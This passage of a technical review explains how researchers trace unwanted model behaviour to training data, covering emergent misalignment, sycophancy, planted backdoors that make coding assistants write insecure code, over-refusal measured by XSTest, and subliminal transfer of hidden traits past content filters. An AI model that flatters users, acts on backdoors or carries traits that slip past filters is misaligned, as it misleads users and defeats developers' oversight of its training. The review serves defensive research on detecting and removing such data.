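The switching-off procedure might have produced the result, so the researchers also trained 1,282 ordinary models, leaving out one image at a time from sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. Because one image is a smaller share of a larger set, they ran another test in which they divided the data into 96 groups and always removed one group. The radius still fell as the dataset grew.

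Looking for the most similar training image also became less reliable as the training set grew. With a generator trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest match to one generated picture was a fifteenth-century painting, and removing that artist's work from the training set changed the picture considerably. With 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another picture was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of his work left the picture largely the same.

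Dai and Gifford suggest that large datasets are redundant, so a model can learn from other images whatever it would have learned from a missing one. They expect the same in other kinds of models but tested only image generators. Their result does not rule out attributing an image to a large group of training examples. Even generators trained on about a billion images occasionally produce a near-copy of one of them.

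## Tracing unwanted behaviour to fine-tuning data

Most of the queries so far have been single replies, such as the slope of a line or the capital of a country. But developers often want to find the fine-tuning examples that led an assistant to flatter its users or give malicious advice, so that they can remove or correct them. A trait like flattery shows in many different replies, and no single reply defines it.

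### What a single reply adds to the score

The simplest approach is to choose one reply that shows the trait and trace it. But the reply's topic and layout also affect the scores, as they can for the slope replies. *Concept Influence* gives an example from a model fine-tuned on biased and false opinions. Asked about revenge, the model recommends a weapon and also mentions identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. When the researchers grouped the training examples by theme, standard influence functions gave the highest scores to themes such as legal terms, tax relief and food.

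The researchers found little difference between using the most extreme reply and averaging the gradients of the top five, so the wording of individual replies may matter less than the revenge example suggests. In theory, averaging should help. Suppose the trait accounts for 10 per cent of the squared length of each reply's gradient, and the other 90 per cent is different in every reply. Averaging five replies leaves the trait's part unchanged and divides the rest by five, so the trait's share rises to 10/28, or 36 per cent. Anything else the replies share, such as numbered lists, also stays in the average.

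### Scoring a direction inside the model

*Concept Influence* replaces the log-probability of a reply with a measurement inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Some traits correspond to a direction in the space of activations, and text that shows the trait moves the activations in that direction. One way to find the direction is to subtract the average activations on ordinary replies from the average on malicious ones, which gives a simple linear probe. Another is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into many directions, of which only a few are active at once. Many of these directions match a recognisable theme.

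The score then takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer and a direction $v$ that represents the trait.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on a test reply and measure how far the activations $a$ point in that direction, $c = v^{\top} a$.
3. Compute the gradient of $c$ with respect to the model's parameters.
4. Correct this gradient for curvature with EK-FAC, and take its dot product with the gradient of each training example's loss.

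With the sign chosen so that a positive score means the example strengthens the trait, this gives

$$\text{score}(z, v) = -\nabla c^{\top}\, (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

(The paper prints its version without the minus sign.)

The test reply still affects the score, because the gradient of $c$ depends on the text that the model is processing. The score doesn't count an example's effect on the parameters of layers after the one where the trait is measured, because the activations at that layer don't depend on them. The researchers measured the trait at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers.

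### Retraining without the selected examples

The researchers tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They used four datasets: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with wrong solutions. Half the examples in each dataset were bad and half were ordinary. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on each dataset, and another language model rated their replies for "evil" and sycophancy from 0 to 100. The researchers ranked the training examples, removed those at one end of the ranking, and fine-tuned again.

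Removing the top examples substantially lowered the trait, and training on only them raised it. In some cases, a model trained on the top 10 to 20 per cent was much more "evil" than one trained on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the full dataset gave an evil score near 1, and the selected subset gave a score about ten times as high. Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on all four datasets. It also did better when the researchers removed whole themes instead of individual examples.

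The comparison favours Concept Influence because finding the direction $v$ requires replies with and without the trait, while standard influence functions received only replies with it. A fairer baseline would contrast influence on a malicious reply with influence on a harmless reply to the same question, which would use similar information. The datasets are also easier than most real ones because half the examples are bad. In the tests by Li and colleagues, gradient similarity failed once harmful examples became rare.

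### Faster approximations and where they fail

Concept Influence takes as long to compute as standard influence. Simplifying the Concept Influence formula in stages gives two much faster methods.

The first simplification is to leave out the curvature. Let $J_q$ and $J_z$ describe how the layer's activations on the test reply and on the training example change with the parameters, and let $g_z$ be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its activations. By the chain rule, the score becomes

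$$-v^{\top} J_q J_z^{\top} g_z$$

The matrix $J_q J_z^{\top}$ describes how a training step on the example affects the test reply. Replacing it with the identity matrix leaves $-v^{\top} g_z$, which depends only on whether training on the example pushes the example's own activations in the direction of the trait. The projection difference method approximates this push by the difference between the activations on the training reply, $a_{\text{train}}$, and those on the reply the model would have given, $a_{\text{own}}$. The vector filter leaves out the model's own reply, so it doesn't require generating any text.

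| Method | What it measures | Seconds per 1,000 examples | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard influence | Effect on the test reply's log-probability | 1,161 | – |
| Concept Influence | Effect on $v^{\top} a$ for the test reply | 1,170 | 1.0 |
| Projection difference | $v^{\top}(a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{own}})$ | 142 | 8.2 |
| Vector filter | $v^{\top} a_{\text{train}}$ | 57 | 20.4 |

These times don't include computing the curvature, so the actual time saved is greater. Both fast methods also work on the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can check a dataset without training on it.

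The vector filter can choose examples that would teach the model little. Suppose the training reply in one example measures 6 on the trait and the model's own reply to the same prompt measures 5. In a second example, the two replies measure 4 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher. Projection difference gives the examples 1 and 4, so it correctly ranks the second higher.

Both methods did well when the training examples resembled the behaviour under study. On the extreme-opinion and medical-advice datasets, they beat standard influence at finding examples that made the Qwen model evil. For sycophancy, projection difference also beat Concept Influence on these two datasets. But both methods were much less reliable on the mathematics data, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. Wrong sums don't look evil, so their activations probably don't point in the "evil"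 direction, even though training on many of them makes the model behave worse elsewhere. The matrix that describes this effect is the one the derivation replaced with the identity.

The researchers also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations in which 2 to 3 per cent of the data is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Using only the 5 per cent that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. This is useful for developers, though the evil scores are all very low. Evil scores also rise with the amount of data, so the relevant comparison is with a random 5 per cent.

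### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same examples

Removing an example is only one way to use a ranking. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of using the same selected examples. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Their query function was the average log-probability of suitable replies to 300 such questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise.

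They fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples. One example that ranked as helpful declines to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. An example at the harmful end asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and gives a confident comparison. From each end of the ranking, the researchers took 2.5 per cent of the data and tried three changes:

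- deleting the examples
- doubling their weight in training
- keeping the questions but replacing the answers, either with abstentions or with attempts to answer

They retrained each model from the same starting point with the same data order and compared its abstention rate throughout training with that of the unmodified run.

Deleting or doubling examples had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Other changes in weight showed no consistent pattern either. This is a poor result for influence functions, because their scores are supposed to predict the effect of changing an example's weight. Rewriting examples had much larger and longer-lasting effects in the intended direction. Rewriting the helpful examples often had a large effect early in training that then faded, while the effect of rewriting the harmful ones could appear later and keep growing,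 though not in every model.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions find good places to intervene, even though changing the weights there achieves little. Their experiment on refusing dangerous requests lets us separate the effect of selection from the effect of rewriting. The table gives our averages of their results for the largest model on five benchmarks. Higher scores mean safer behaviour, and the average without any change was 0.81.

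| Change | Helpful examples | Harmful examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Double the weight | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Delete | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Most of the damage from rewriting answers so that they comply doesn't depend on the ranking. Rewriting random examples lowered the average by 0.26, about three quarters of the drop from rewriting the helpful ones, and rewriting the harmful ones did no more damage than rewriting random ones. The ranking matters more for making the model safer, where random rewriting had no benefit, but those gains are small.

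Luo and colleagues infer that making the model safer may also make it refuse harmless requests. They base this on XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, where the score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 after they rewrote the helpful examples to refuse. However, the score was also 0.252 after they rewrote the same examples to comply, which should have made refusals rarer, so excessive refusal can't explain both results.

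For abstention, they also compared influence with a probe for unanswerable questions. Rewriting the examples that scored highest on the probe reduced abstention about as well as rewriting those chosen by influence, but was much less effective at increasing it. They suggest that many of the probe's examples already contained abstentions, which left little to change. If so, the best examples to rewrite for more abstention would be unanswerable questions with confident answers, which a person or a language model could look for directly.

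Preference data allow a similar intervention without new text. Each prompt comes with an accepted and a rejected reply, and training makes the accepted one more likely. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* studied a harmful behaviour that arose during the normal preference training of OLMo 2. The researchers ranked the data, then either removed the top 30,000 examples or swapped their accepted and rejected labels before training again.

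### Asking a language model to judge the examples

A language model can read each training example and decide whether it shows the unwanted behaviour. This requires no gradients, and the model can give a reason that a person can check.

Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which takes insecure code that a coding assistant has produced and looks for the training examples that taught the assistant to write it. A language model first summarises the flaw without details such as variable names. A search tool then finds the 500 training files closest to it in logic, and the language model checks each of them for the same flaw.

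In tests with a few planted examples among more than a million ordinary files, CodeTracer missed fewer than 3 per cent of the planted ones. Removing the files it found almost eliminated the insecure behaviour. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost about a third of a dollar. At the same price per file, judging all million files would cost roughly 670 dollars, so a developer could afford to judge a whole fine-tuning set of that size. A pretraining corpus of billions of documents would need a search step first, and any document the search missed would not reach the judge.

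The planted flaws also occur in ordinary code, so Help Net Security warns that a low false alarm rate means little unless the test's ordinary files contain them too. Even a 1 per cent rate would mean 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless files. But an insecure file that nobody planted can still teach a model to write insecure code. The judge finds examples that show the flaw but cannot measure how much each one changed the model.

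A judge is therefore enough when a developer knows what the unwanted behaviour is, individual examples show it, and removing a few harmless examples by mistake does little damage. It is less suitable for data such as the wrong sums, because a judge checking for malice would find only arithmetic errors. The developer still needs to retrain the model without the flagged examples to confirm that they caused the behaviour.

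Filtering can also fail when the judge is accurate. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* considers several reasons why a behaviour might survive the removal of the examples that show it. The remaining examples may contain mild, hard-to-detect versions of the behaviour. The replies may suggest a certain kind of character, whose other traits the model then adopts. Or the trait may pass through unrelated data.

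### Traits that no single document shows

The last possibility is called subliminal learning. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on these numbers preferred owls more often than a student trained on numbers from the same teacher without that preference. The effect also occurred with other traits, including misalignment, and with code instead of numbers.

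*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. If so, thousands of documents may each push the student slightly in the same direction. Suppose 4,000 documents have an average effect of 1 on the trait, and each document's estimated score has a random error of 10. The sum of the scores would have an error of about 630, and the total effect of 4,000 is more than six times that. But the error in each score is ten times the average effect, so the ranking of individual documents would be almost entirely noise.

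Developers often train new models on the replies of existing ones, which can pass on unwanted traits. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy reproduced this transfer between openly available models, with traits such as frequent negative emotion. The traits can survive even when every document that obviously shows them is removed.

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) studied the problem with a dataset called Phantom Transfer. A teacher model that favours a particular subject answers ordinary requests, and a filter removes open references to that subject. A student model trained on the answers still comes to favour the subject. The main results below come second-hand from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by a language model. According to this summary, the study covered four subjects, with 4,000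 answers for each setting. Every answer had a clean twin, which was an answer to the same request from a teacher that did not favour the subject. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student.

Rosser and colleagues first tried to identify the trait without being told what it was. Their method, GradDiff, produced labels that matched the theme of each of the four subjects, such as British spelling for the United Kingdom, while the labels from a competing method, ActDiff, were less clearly related. Their names suggest that GradDiff compares gradients and ActDiff compares activations. The labels help narrow the search, but "British spelling" doesn't establish that the student admires the United Kingdom, so someone would also have to test the student's attitude.

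Activations can still reveal a good deal about what fine-tuning has taught a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in the activations, from which researchers can work out the subject. In a test in *Concept Influence*, researchers fine-tuned a small model to misbehave in response to a trigger, then looked for directions that were new after fine-tuning. They could rank the responsible examples highly without using the trigger. This task was easier than Phantom Transfer because the examples openly contained the bad behaviour.

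Once the trait was known, MAGIC and a language-model judge were the strongest methods for removing it. Replacing documents with their clean twins generally worked better than dropping them. Replacing random documents also helped, so part of the benefit came from adding clean data.

Rosser and colleagues then introduced SwapMagic, which chooses documents to replace. The effect of a replacement is the effect of the clean twin minus the effect of the original. If a document and its twin both strengthen the trait by 0.3, replacing one with the other doesn't change the trait, however high the document ranks. If the document strengthens the trait by 0.2 and its twin weakens it by 0.2, the replacement weakens the trait by 0.4.

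The table gives Barlark's figures for the share of the student's answers that mention the subject. In the first test, the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the documents in the poisoned dataset with clean ones. In the second, they replaced half of the clean dataset with poisoned documents.

| How they chose the documents | Poisoned data, 1% replaced with clean | Clean data, 50% replaced with poisoned |
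|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% | – |
| Random | 61% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | 54% | 5% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |

The judge did better than chance even though no document openly showed the trait, but MAGIC reduced the mentions almost three times as much. If replacing only 40 of the 4,000 documents (1%) halves the mentions, the signal can't be spread perfectly evenly. Those 40 documents didn't necessarily teach the student half of its attitude, because SwapMagic may have found 40 clean answers that push strongly against the trait, which could cancel the effect of poisoned documents that remain in the dataset.

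In the second test, the effects of individual documents again do not simply add together. The full poisoned dataset produced mentions in 63 per cent of answers and a random half produced none, although a simple sum would predict about 30 per cent for that half. The half that SwapMagic selected produced slightly more mentions than the full dataset, so the combination of documents matters as well as their number.

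These methods take a lot of computation, and the swaps require a clean counterpart for every document, which developers investigating real datasets rarely have. Rosser and colleagues also describe Phantom Transfer as an unrealistically favourable setting, because it is unusually easy to predict how changes to its data will affect training. Their preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative.
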